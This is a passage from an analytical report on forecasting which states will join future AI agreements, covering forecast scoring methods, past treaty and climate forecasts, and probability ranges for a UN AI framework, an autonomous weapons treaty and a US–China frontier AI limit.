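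Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capability, so that governments can judge one another by what their systems do. The drawback is that governments can respond to a violation only after it has done damage. Such a rule lets a threatened state keep its technology, and should worry it less than a ban on development would.

### No stockpile, and many private owners

No government can count its military AI the way Finland could count and destroy about a million mines. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), noted in May that there was no common definition of an autonomous weapon, and that a weapon can be autonomous without AI if it follows a preset sequence of tasks. The text that experts agreed on in Geneva in September contains a definition but no list of who has such weapons.

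Misclassifying states' exposure at random will make its effect look weaker than it is. Suppose that 80 percent of safe states and 40 percent of exposed states would join a ban, and that there are equally many of each (invented figures). If researchers put a quarter of each group in the wrong category, they will see 70 and 50 percent, which is half the real difference.

The lack of a stockpile may also change when threats matter. A state that has destroyed its mines needs time and money to replace them, while one that has stopped using a piece of software can probably start again quickly. That makes joining less risky for a frightened government, but it also makes its rival's promise less reassuring. Threats might therefore affect who joins an AI agreement less than who still complies with it in a crisis.

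Companies own much of the most advanced AI, which should generally weaken the link between the threats a state faces and its refusal to join an agreement. A government that faces few threats may still reject a strict agreement to protect an industry, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect, and a model based only on security threats will not predict that. Inspections could also expose trade secrets. Manufacturers pressed for limits on inspectors for this reason during the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations, according to Vaynman and Volpe.

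Private ownership could have the opposite effect on a threatened state without large AI companies of its own. Such a state must buy what it needs from firms in a few countries, and those firms or their governments may set conditions. These suppliers could press it to join or reject an agreement, much as Canada pressed Italy and South Korea to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

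## How accurate are forecasts of which states will join?

Studies of older treaties explain decisions that governments had already made. Forecasters have a harder task, because they must commit to a probability before governments decide and can't adjust their explanation afterwards. Hardly anyone seems to have published forecasts of treaty membership and then checked them, so most of the evidence comes from research on civil wars, climate talks and lawmaking in the European Union. In these fields, forecasters have often done little better than a simple guess.

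### Why a significant predictor can forecast badly

Ward, Greenhill and Bakke argued in *The perils of policy by p-value* (2010) that large statistical studies of civil war had produced many statistically significant results but little accurate guidance about where the next war would start. They thought researchers had paid too much attention to significance and too little to prediction.

A statistically significant difference, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, may still be too small to improve a forecast. Suppose that 80 of 100 states without a rival join a treaty, and 60 of 100 states with a rival do (invented figures). Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about twice in a thousand tries, so rivalry is a highly significant predictor. But most states in both groups join, so the best guess for any single state is that it will join. A forecaster who guesses this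 way will be right 70 percent of the time, and knowing which states have rivals won't improve that.

With enough data, even a tiny effect becomes statistically significant. Risse analyzed enough votes to detect the small effect of having a major-power rival, but that effect is almost no help in predicting a particular vote.

*Prediction and cross validation* (Kindel 2016), a set of slides on the article by Ward and colleagues, retested two well-known models of civil war. Given one case in which a war began and one in which none did, the first model assigned the higher risk to the right case about 81 percent of the time and the second about 74 percent. Both did better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. But civil wars rarely start, so most of the countries that such a model ranks as risky will stay at peace in any given year. Forecasts of which few states will refuse a popular treaty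 have the same problem.

Policy advice is also a kind of forecast, as Gleditsch argues in *One without the Other?*, because anyone who recommends a policy is claiming to know what it will lead to. Rosendorf's warning to campaigners about insisting on a ban is one such forecast, and it has held up well so far, although the governments it named had made their doubts public long before.

### Testing a model on cases it has not seen

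A model can fit past decisions closely because it has matched chance features of those decisions as well as their causes. An out-of-sample test guards against this by checking the model on cases not used to build it. Kindel describes a version in which the researcher divides the data into equal groups, fits the model to all but one, and predicts the group left out, repeating this for each group in turn.

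Kindel also warns that the test will greatly exaggerate a model's accuracy if researchers choose their predictors by looking at all the data first. A communist past, which neatly divided the European NATO members on the last REAIM text, is a predictor found in this way.

Models that predict treaty membership need a stricter test than randomly splitting states into training and test data. If the training data for a model of who leaves the mine ban includes Latvia and Lithuania, predicting Estonia's exit is easy, because the three states planned their exits together. A harder test leaves a whole region or treaty out of the training data. The most realistic test uses only information that was available before the treaty opened for signature.

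### The Brier score

Counting correct answers is a poor way to score forecasts of a popular treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties out of 197 possible ones, so "everyone joins" is right 98 percent of the time and misses every holdout. The Brier score uses the probabilities instead:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here N is the number of states, p is the forecast probability that a state joins, and y is 1 if it joins and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 percent for every state scores 0.25.

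The table compares three invented forecasts for the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the third, the forecaster lists ten states as doubtful, including Egypt, Israel and North Korea but not South Sudan.

| Forecast | Right on yes or no | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for every state | 98% | 0.0203 |
| 98% for every state | 98% | 0.0199 |
| 60% for ten doubtful states, 99% for the rest | 98% | 0.0162 |

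All three forecasts are equally accurate as yes-or-no predictions, because none gives any state less than a 50 percent chance of joining. The third is the most useful, with a Brier score 18 percent lower than the second's. Most of its remaining error comes from South Sudan and the seven doubtful states that joined.

A Brier score needs to be compared with a baseline, which is the score of a simple forecast such as giving every state the average chance of joining. A score of 0.20 would be very poor for the chemical convention but respectable for the ban on cluster munitions, where that simple forecast scores about 0.245. In the invented rivalry example, giving every state a 70 percent chance scores 0.21, and using the rivalries lowers this only to 0.20. For the nuclear ban, Mathy's main combination of conditions lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.15, though the flaw in his measure of regional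 pressure probably exaggerates the improvement.

The first and third REAIM lists allow a small test on AI. A prediction in 2023 that the 57 states on the first list, and no others, would endorse the 2026 text would have been right for 157 of the 193 UN members, or 81 percent. Predicting that nobody would endorse it would have been right for 77 percent. The first prediction would have included 33 of the 45 actual endorsers, but also 24 states that did not endorse, among them the United States and China.

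That confident prediction would have had a slightly worse Brier score (0.187 against 0.183) than giving every state a 30 percent chance, the share that endorsed in 2023. A more cautious version, with 80 percent for the earlier endorsers and 10 percent for everyone else, would have done better, scoring 0.14. Past endorsement is therefore useful for forecasting, but a forecaster who treats it as certain loses the benefit. A model of security exposure would be worth using only if it beat the cautious version, which uses no information about threats.

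### The Paris climate forecasts

*Predicting Paris* (2016), by Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, is a rare public test of several forecasting methods on the same negotiation. Before the Paris climate conference of December 2015, they forecast how governments would settle 13 disputed issues. Each issue had a scale from 0 to 100. On the goal for 2050, for example, 0 meant no goal, 20 a goal without a number and 100 net zero emissions.

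The researchers surveyed experts in September, and 38 of the 104 they invited replied. They also ran two computer simulations of bargaining among 16 countries and groups of countries. They used 185 documents and interviews with negotiators to estimate where each country or group stood on every issue, how much it cared and how much influence it had.

In the Exchange Model, two governments trade support, each giving way on an issue it cares less about. The researchers ran one version in which any two issues could be traded and another that allowed trades only between related issues. In the Predictioneer's Game, designed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, governments make each other offers but can also use costly pressure, and each is unsure whether the other would give in or retaliate.

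The table shows how far the forecasts were from the agreement, on average, with a baseline of guessing 50 on every issue.

| Method | Average error | Issues within 10 points | Issues more than 30 points off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the experts | 14.9 | 6 | 1 |
| Exchange Model, related issues only | 18.6 | 2 | 1 |
| Guessing 50 every time | 18.8 | 4 | 1 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 19.5 | 4 | 2 |
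| Typical individual expert | 20.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Exchange Model, all issues | 24.4 | 0 | 3 |

The simulations needed months of data collection and were no more accurate than always guessing the middle of the scale. The average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate, though 13 issues are too few to show that it would reliably beat either simulation.

Averaging the experts' forecasts removed more than a quarter of the error, which makes it an easy improvement for anyone who can ask several people. The size of that gain is more informative than the fact that the average was closer to the outcome than the typical individual on all 13 issues, because an average forecast can never be further off than the individual forecasts are on average. For example, if one expert guesses 0 and another 100 and the answer is 50, each is wrong by 50 points and their average is exactly right.

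The experts' predictions were most accurate on climate finance and least accurate on the emissions goal for 2100. According to Climate Home News, 68 percent of them expected governments to promise an unspecified increase above $100 billion a year, which is what happened. The simulations predicted far too large an increase. For the 2100 goal, the experts' average prediction was 33, between a vague goal and net zero. The agreement came close to promising net zero emissions in the second half of the century, which scored 80. All three simulations were within 11 points of that score.

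The outcomes used to check the forecasts are themselves uncertain. Sprinz and colleagues asked 12 other experts to score the finished agreement. Six did, and their scores differed by more than 20 points on eight of the 13 issues. The researchers, who included the designers of both simulations, then scored the agreement themselves. Because informed readers can disagree by more than 20 points about the same text, a gap of one or two points between forecasting methods is meaningless.

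Both simulations had also produced pessimistic forecasts before the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, and the Exchange Model had correctly identified two disputes that would block a deal. These successes came from only one conference.

These forecasts all concerned what an agreement would contain, and none gives the probability that a particular state would join, so the Paris results are only indirect evidence about forecasts of membership. They do suggest that a forecaster who must first predict an AI agreement's text will start with a large error.

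### Bueno de Mesquita's record

Bueno de Mesquita has made hundreds of forecasts with the Predictioneer's Game and an earlier model. In one of the best known, he predicted in 1984 that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would dominate Iranian politics after Ayatollah Khomeini. Five years later, Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's reputation owes much to a claim that his forecasts are right 90 percent of the time. The Hoover Institution traces the claim to Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, who said the agency had tested an earlier version of his model on scores of issues before the events happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock replied that a weather forecaster in Phoenix could be right 90 percent of the time by always predicting no rain. In *Reading tarot on K Street*, Tetlock notes that most forecasters in his competitions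 could not beat a rule that predicted "more of the same".

*Judging Judgment* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita's response to Tetlock, gives more of Feder's results. The CIA's experts, who had supplied the model's data, also got the direction right 90 percent of the time. But the model was exactly right in about 60 percent of cases, twice as often as the experts. That is a substantial advantage in precision if "exactly right" meant the same thing for both, but the model's famous 90 percent figure doesn't measure it.

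Bueno de Mesquita also tested the newer model against the assumption that nothing would change. He gave the model data from 1980 and had it predict how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008. Assuming no change was more accurate during the 1980s, and the model was more accurate after about 1990. But he ran the test long after the Cold War ended, when it was well known that many countries had become democracies, so it is a weaker test than it looks. The result for the first decade is also more relevant to a treaty, since forecasters usually want to know who will join in the next few years.

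Tests on European Union decisions have had mixed results. Bueno de Mesquita's earlier model did well in 1994 but was less accurate than other models in a larger test in 2006. His newer model was more accurate than its competitors in most of the tests in his *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011). Schneider, Finke and Bailer compared a different family of models on 66 EU decisions in *Bargaining Power in the European Union*. The most accurate one took account of how much each government cared about the issue, while models based on governments' resources were less accurate on average. A forecaster of AI agreements might therefore learn more from how much a government cares about the subject than from how powerful it is.

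Outsiders have had trouble checking the earlier model because Bueno de Mesquita's former firm owns the computer code. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, rebuilt the model from his publications while working for Australia's defence research organization. Their first example was how long ten European governments would wait to apply emission standards to medium-sized cars. The governments preferred delays ranging from four to ten years. Bueno de Mesquita had reported a forecast of 8.35 years, rising to 9.05 if the talks went on, and the governments settled on 8.83.

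A simple baseline for this case is the average of the governments' positions, weighted by influence and interest:

Σ (influence × interest × position) / Σ (influence × interest)

With the published data this comes to 7.4 years, so the original forecast was much better than the baseline. The rebuilt model's first forecast, 8.4 years, was also good. But its forecast then moved to 9.9, fell to 7.4 in the sixth round of simulated bargaining and rose to 9.6 in the eighth, so the result depended on when someone stopped the simulation.

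Scholz and colleagues also found that changing one arbitrary setting, the chance that a government left alone keeps its position, could reverse which of two governments expected to gain from a challenge. When they tried to reproduce a second published example, they got "wildly different results". They concluded that it was too early to adopt the model. Their reconstruction may contain mistakes, since the published descriptions are incomplete and sometimes inconsistent. Still, it is hard to trust a method on a new problem when outsiders can't reproduce its published results.

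### Forecasts about AI agreements

A student project from Delhi tried to predict national positions on banning autonomous weapons. It compared declared positions with six possible explanations: domestic development of the weapons, ethics and human rights, military requirements, public opinion, technical capability and the potential for trade. Only military requirements and technical capability were significantly linked to a state's position. The project then used these two in a linear regression to predict the positions of states that had not declared one.

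The result for capability agrees with Rosendorf's, but the result for ethics does not, since Rosendorf found that states with a strong humanitarian record were more likely to support a ban. The two studies measured capability and ethics differently, and a factor that is not statistically significant in a small dataset may still matter.

The method also has the weakness Kindel warns about, because it uses the same positions to choose the two predictors and to fit the model. Governments that say nothing may also differ from those that speak. Many may be small states with few diplomats, whose silence would have little to do with military requirements or technical capability.

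Public statements for or against a binding instrument, made after the predictions, would be a fairer test of them than the General Assembly's later votes on autonomous weapons. Support in those votes has been so high that predicting "yes" for every undeclared state would probably score very well, and a yes vote doesn't commit a state to a ban. The test would also compare the model with the rule that a state will take the same position as most of its region.

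Forecasting websites have a few more predictions. On Metaculus, volunteers submit probabilities, which the site later scores. One question asks whether the United States will sign a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before 2031. In December 2024, the page of the question's author, crule, listed an estimate of 11 percent from 46 forecasters. By October 2025, Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) gave an estimate of 5 percent from 48 forecasters.

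The fall looks sensible because the United States has since voted against negotiations and helped to block a mandate for a treaty. But the question will probably stay open until 2031. If the United States doesn't sign, the earlier estimate will score 0.0121 and the later one 0.0025. Both scores are so close to zero that we will learn little from them about the forecasters' skill.

The prediction market question *A new international treaty on autonomous weapon systems by 2025-03-23?* had an earlier deadline. No such treaty existed by that date, so traders who bet on "no" were right. This outcome was easy to predict because the UN talks had not reached formal negotiations.

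The most instructive resolved forecast is about companies. In July 2018, Anthony (2018) asked Metaculus users how many of ten leading AI companies would promise not to develop lethal autonomous weapons, in a question titled *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge not to*. The 96 forecasters expected about six to promise, but only two did. A guess of five, the middle of the range, would have been closer. One question about companies is weak evidence about states, but the forecasters may have assumed that most of those invited would make a promise that carried no penalties. The same assumption would have overestimated the closing-day count at A Coruña, where 35 of the 85 governments attending had given their endorsement.

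### The main sources of error

The shortage of treaties is a serious obstacle to accurate forecasts. A dataset with 197 states and twenty treaties has nearly 4,000 rows, but only twenty treaty texts and twenty sets of sponsors. If something about a new agreement makes it unusually attractive, the forecasts for most states will be wrong in the same direction, however many states are in the data.

Governments also change faster than the facts that most models use. The United States reversed its vote on autonomous weapons after Donald Trump returned to office. It joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again under Trump. A forecaster could include the chance of each election result, but the treaty forecast would then depend on an election forecast.

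Many other predictors are unknown when the forecast matters. Regional pressure is zero on the day a treaty opens, and a rival's decision may come years later. A state's stake in autonomous weapons will depend on which weapons exist when the treaty opens. On a Metaculus question from May 2025, 17 forecasters gave a median date of May 2031 for the first fully autonomous lethal weapon in a major economy's armed forces. The middle half of their combined forecast ran from April 2029 to July 2037. If a treaty opened in 2029, states might have to decide before they knew what they were giving up, but by 2037 the weapons might already be in service.

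The forecasting error that is hardest to remove arises because negotiators change the text to attract signers. In an invented example, a government has a 90 percent chance of joining a weak agreement and a 20 percent chance of joining a strict one, and negotiators are equally likely to produce either. Even a forecaster who knows these odds can do no better than predict a 55 percent chance of joining. That forecast has an expected Brier score of about 0.25, roughly the same as a forecast of 50 percent. Once the text is final, the forecaster can use the probability for that agreement, which cuts the expected score by about half.

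A correct forecast can also look wrong later because negotiators acted on it. If diplomats expect Russia to refuse a draft with prohibitions, they may remove them, and Russia may then accept what remains. The delegates in Geneva did much the same in November 2026 to win every member's consent. Forecasters should therefore attach each probability to a particular draft and record a new probability whenever the operative wording changes.

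## Who would join the next AI agreements?

Governments and researchers have called for at least three more AI agreements. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants a global framework for managing AI risks. Dozens of governments want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Some researchers want the United States and China to lead a limit on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. None of these has an agreed text, so a forecaster has to assume the terms of each.

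### A forecasting procedure

1. Write down what the text forbids, whether it is legally binding and what will count as joining.
2. Identify the states that would have to give something up.
3. Find the past agreements that most resemble it, and use the share of states that joined them as a starting rate.
4. Raise or lower that rate for each state, depending on whether its rivals, its regional peers and its patron are likely to join.
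5. Write down a probability for each state and a date for scoring it.

Predicting who will join an agreement starts with its text, because the wording can matter more than any characteristic of the states. In late 2025, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on two resolutions about military AI. The general resolution passed by 163 votes to 5. The resolution on the risks of using AI in the command of nuclear weapons passed by only 118 to 9, according to the United Nations, with France among the nine opposed. Each state had the same allies and enemies in both votes, so a change in alliances or rivalries can't explain the difference.

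A forecaster also needs a probability that the agreement will open for signature. If a treaty has a 30 percent chance of opening and a state has a 40 percent chance of joining once it opens, the state has a 12 percent chance of joining. If no treaty opens by the deadline, the forecaster scores only the 30 percent forecast, because the 40 percent forecast assumed that a treaty would open.

The table gives ranges for four kinds of state. The leading AI powers are the United States and China. The 34 allies are the other NATO members, Australia, Japan and South Korea. About 20 threatened lesser powers, including India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Ukraine and North Korea, have a serious enemy and no firm American guarantee. The other 136 or so UN members have little stake in the technology, but this grouping is rough and includes a few rich states that invest heavily in AI. Russia has its own row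 because it is a major power whose AI companies are far behind, so it fits none of the groups.

| | Votes for a UN framework | Bound by an autonomous weapons treaty five years after it opens | Bound by a frontier AI limit five years after it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10–30% | 1–3% | 55–80% |
| China | 80–95% | 2–8% | 70–90% |
| Russia | 30–70% | 1–2% | 20–50% |
| American allies (34) | 80–95% | 25–50% | 70–90% |
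| Threatened lesser powers (about 20) | 55–85% | 5–20% | 35–65% |
| States with little stake (about 136) | 65–90% | 35–60% | 45–70% |
| Expected number of states | 128–174 | 57–103 | 93–141 |

Every percentage is a judgment rather than the output of a statistical model. Each is conditional on the agreement reaching a vote or opening for signature. The last row is the sum of each group's probability multiplied by its size.

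### A UN framework for AI risks

On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. He wanted it to include independent oversight, credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (AFP, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day, he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

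There is perhaps a 30 to 50 percent chance that the General Assembly will vote on a non-binding resolution with these elements by 23 November 2027. A state that votes yes would count as joining. The chance that the text also creates an oversight body with real power over governments or companies is perhaps 5 to 10 percent.

Only the few states whose companies build frontier AI systems, above all the United States and China, would give something up by joining. They would face pressure to let outsiders test those systems.

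Recent UN votes give a starting rate. In February 2026, 117 states, or 61 percent of the UN's members, voted to appoint the scientific panel on AI. The general resolution on military AI got yes votes from 84 percent of members. Another 74 states abstained or did not vote on the panel, far more than had any obvious reason to object. For a state with little at stake, the main uncertainty is probably whether its delegate will attend the vote.

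The American range is low because the United States voted against the scientific panel and has said it rejects global governance of AI. It also switched from yes in 2024 to no in 2025 on the general military AI resolution. Its delegation feared "starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that in September 2026 President Trump had AI executives sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation. But the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which included no oversight. If the UN draft also dropped independent oversight, the American probability might rise to about 50 percent.

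The framework would probably not lose many other votes if the United States refused to join. Of the 34 allies, 79 percent endorsed the last REAIM text after the United States had declined it, and a UN vote requires even less of them.

The first sign to watch for is whether Guterres's successor takes up the request after he leaves office at the end of 2026. If no group of governments has circulated a draft by the middle of 2027, the chance of a vote by November should fall to perhaps 10 percent. The Assembly might also adopt the text by consensus, which would make a forecast of yes votes impossible to score. A careful forecaster would choose a substitute question in advance, such as which governments will agree to share their safety test results.

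### A binding treaty on autonomous weapons

A treaty could be negotiated within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons or outside it. According to Jurist, the experts who will draft an instrument in Geneva during 2027 and 2028 are also to recommend whether it should be binding. Because the convention works by consensus, Russia or the United States could block a binding protocol there. The governments that banned cluster munitions negotiated outside the convention. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thinks the most committed states are increasingly prepared to do the same if the Geneva talks stay blocked (Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

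The forecast in the table assumes that they leave and that their treaty bans weapons that attack people without human control and restricts the rest. Such a treaty has perhaps a 15 to 30 percent chance of opening for signature by the end of 2030. The cluster munition talks took two years, so a walkout at the end of 2028 would leave just enough time.

States have joined past bans at very different rates. The mine ban had more than 125 parties within six years, while the TPNW had 68 after a little over five. The TPNW is probably the better guide, because many armies had come to see landmines as marginal, while autonomous drones are becoming more valuable. Deen quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, calling drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". The 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one are close to an upper limit for the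 early years, because some of them will object to the text and others will be slow to ratify.

China gets a slightly higher probability than the United States or Russia because it has not been a consistent opponent. It abstained in the committee vote on the first resolution about autonomous weapons in 2023, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, and it was not among the five states that voted against negotiations in October 2026. American allies are hard to predict. Many in Western Europe accepted the bans on mines and cluster munitions even though the United States refused, but none joined the TPNW. Pakistan and Egypt have pressed for progress on autonomous weapons, but Pakistan would probably wait for India to join, and Egypt for Israel.

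States with little stake largely determine the total number of members. Raising their probability of joining from 35 to 60 percent adds 34 members, while raising that of the threatened lesser powers from 5 to 20 percent adds only three. A forecaster predicting only the number of members can therefore badly misjudge how threat affects joining and still be close to the right total.

If the Geneva talks instead produced a binding protocol with no prohibitions, perhaps 30 to 50 percent of the threatened lesser powers would join within five years, because they could keep their weapons. Safe states might join more slowly than they would join a ban, because campaigners would have less reason to praise them.

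The clearest sign of a coming treaty would be a government offering to host talks outside the convention. Procedural trouble in Geneva would be another sign. In November 2026 Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak, and Rauf says the conference never formally adopted its agenda. A repeat in 2027 would make a walkout more likely. A binding protocol would become more likely if the draft kept real prohibitions and Russia did not object.

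### What would a limit on frontier AI require?

The most ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that warns of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system and outlaw research toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Because the members would not trust one another, they would track AI chips and check how the chips' owners use them. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not yet exist.

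Computing power appeals to people who design such limits because it depends on physical chips from a few suppliers. That should help with the verification problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe, since counting chips reveals less about a rival than reading its code. But inspectors would also have to learn what the chips are doing, and the same data centre may serve companies, spies and armed forces.

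Proposals differ widely on where to set the cap. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), lists suggested thresholds for regulation from 10^21 to 10^25 training operations. A single high-end chip can perform 10^21 operations in about a month, so that threshold would affect universities and small companies in most countries. Reaching 10^25 in the same time would take ten thousand such chips, so that threshold would affect only a few companies. The second step of the procedure therefore gives a different list of states for each threshold.

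The cap would also have to change over time. As programmers find more efficient methods, a given amount of computing power produces a more capable system, so most proposals let members revise the threshold, in one case every year. A government would join without knowing how strict the limit would become. Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder treaty that would allow audited development above the threshold but let national AI safety institutes order a pause. They note that tests cannot yet certify that a system is safe, so governments would have ample room to dispute such an order.

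### How would a limit end?

States may also hesitate to join because they don't know when their obligations would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the exit clauses of earlier weapons and environmental treaties. The clauses contain rules for a state that wants to leave, but no conditions under which the treaty has achieved its purpose and ends for everyone.

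Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. If the limit instead simply expired on a fixed date, companies could spend the last year preparing to race ahead. If it ended after a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause an incident.

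A member could also leave early after "extraordinary events", with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a large data centre so far, which took about four months. If a state outside the agreement started building one, members might need to be out of the agreement by the time it was ready. However, the notice period gives much less protection against another member, because a government that already has chips running permitted systems could start a forbidden training run on the day its notice expired.

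Easy exit should make states more willing to join, as Helfer argued about treaties in general, but it also makes a rival's promise less reliable. For the United States the first effect is probably larger, because Finke estimates that it is about seven months ahead of China, and it would lose that lead for good under a permanent limit. If the agreement had no end date and no right to withdraw, the American range in the table would be closer to 35 to 60 percent.

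### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would count.

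Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI, although the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just beforehand (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

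None of this limits either side's AI development or lets one inspect the other. There is perhaps a 3 to 10 percent chance that an agreement with verified limits will open for signature by the end of 2030. The table's figures for the two powers are high only because they assume both have already negotiated a text. The American range is lower than China's mainly because a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

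Fear could bring the United States and China to an agreement sooner than trust would. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a hypothetical case in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China fears that the United States will use the system to reach superintelligence, and threatens war. To avoid war, the two countries agree to slow American development, and China does most of the checking. In this scenario, China, the threatened state, wants the agreement because it would give up little while the United States would give up a great deal.

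For other states, the closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the two countries with the largest chemical arsenals backed it and members restricted trade with outsiders. A little over four years after it opened for signature, it had 87 parties, or 45 percent of the states that could join. Washington and Beijing could raise that share for an AI agreement by selling advanced chips only to members. Some threatened lesser powers would still resist. India has refused to join the NPT for more than half a century, and it might see a cap on AI as another treaty that preserves other countries' lead.

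A trial inspection would be the most informative early sign. If each government let the other's experts check how one data centre used its chips, the chance of an agreed text by 2030 might rise to between 10 and 25 percent. A published list of incidents that both sides must report would raise the chance less. Another round of American export controls would lower it a little, because the controls would suggest that the US government still prefers to stay ahead.

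### South Korea's three decisions

South Korea has a hostile neighbour, a large arms industry and an American security guarantee. The adjustments below multiply the odds of joining, and their sizes are also judgments.

For the UN framework, the middle of the range for allies is about 87 percent, or odds of 7 to 1. South Korea has hosted AI summits and co-sponsored a UN resolution on military AI, so doubling its odds to 14 to 1, or 93 percent, seems reasonable. An American no vote would hardly change this estimate, because South Korea endorsed the last REAIM text without the United States.

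For the autonomous weapons treaty, the middle of the range is about 37 percent, or odds of 0.6 to 1. South Korea's odds fall to a quarter of that, or 0.15, because North Korea would almost certainly stay outside the treaty and autonomous weapons would be useful against its army. South Korea also refused the bans on mines and cluster munitions, which lowers the odds further. But it refused them largely because of North Korea, so a large second reduction would count the same fact twice. Halving the odds gives 0.075, or about 7 percent.

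For the frontier limit, nearly everything depends on the patron. If the United States joined, South Korea would follow with a probability of perhaps 95 percent. If the American government signed but the Senate refused, the probability might be 50 percent. With a 67 percent chance that the United States joins, the result is

0.67 × 0.95 + 0.33 × 0.50 = 0.80

North Korea would probably refuse this agreement as well, but it has too few advanced chips for its refusal to matter much. South Korea's chip makers might object to tracking and lost sales, which is one reason the first figure is not higher.

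South Korea's exposure to danger is the same in all three cases, but its probabilities of joining are 93, 7 and 80 percent. A single score for its willingness to join AI agreements would be badly wrong in at least one case.

### The members that matter

An agreement can have many members and still lack the ones it needs. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 178 parties, but it can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States, have not.

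The UN framework could get 150 votes and still achieve little if the United States kept its companies out of the testing. The autonomous weapons treaty would depend less on any one state, but with 80 members and none of the leading producers, it would restrain few of the weapons now in development. It might still change what other governments are willing to do openly, as the mine ban did when the United States accepted most of its rules without joining.

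A frontier limit could fail because one state stayed out, even if 150 others joined. In the imagined case of the American company, the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. If every other state joined and the United States refused, the limit would cover only the remaining 20 percent of chips. An agreement between only the United States and China would cover far more.

The most important forecast for a frontier limit is therefore the chance that both powers join. The midpoints of the table's ranges are about 67 percent for the United States and 80 percent for China. If their decisions were independent, the chance of both joining would be 0.67 × 0.80, or 54 percent. But each would be much more likely to join if the other did, so the true figure is probably higher, though it can't exceed 67 percent. The chance that a text opens by the end of 2030 is 3 to 10 percent, so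 the chance that one opens by then and binds both powers within five years of its opening is about 2 to 7 percent.
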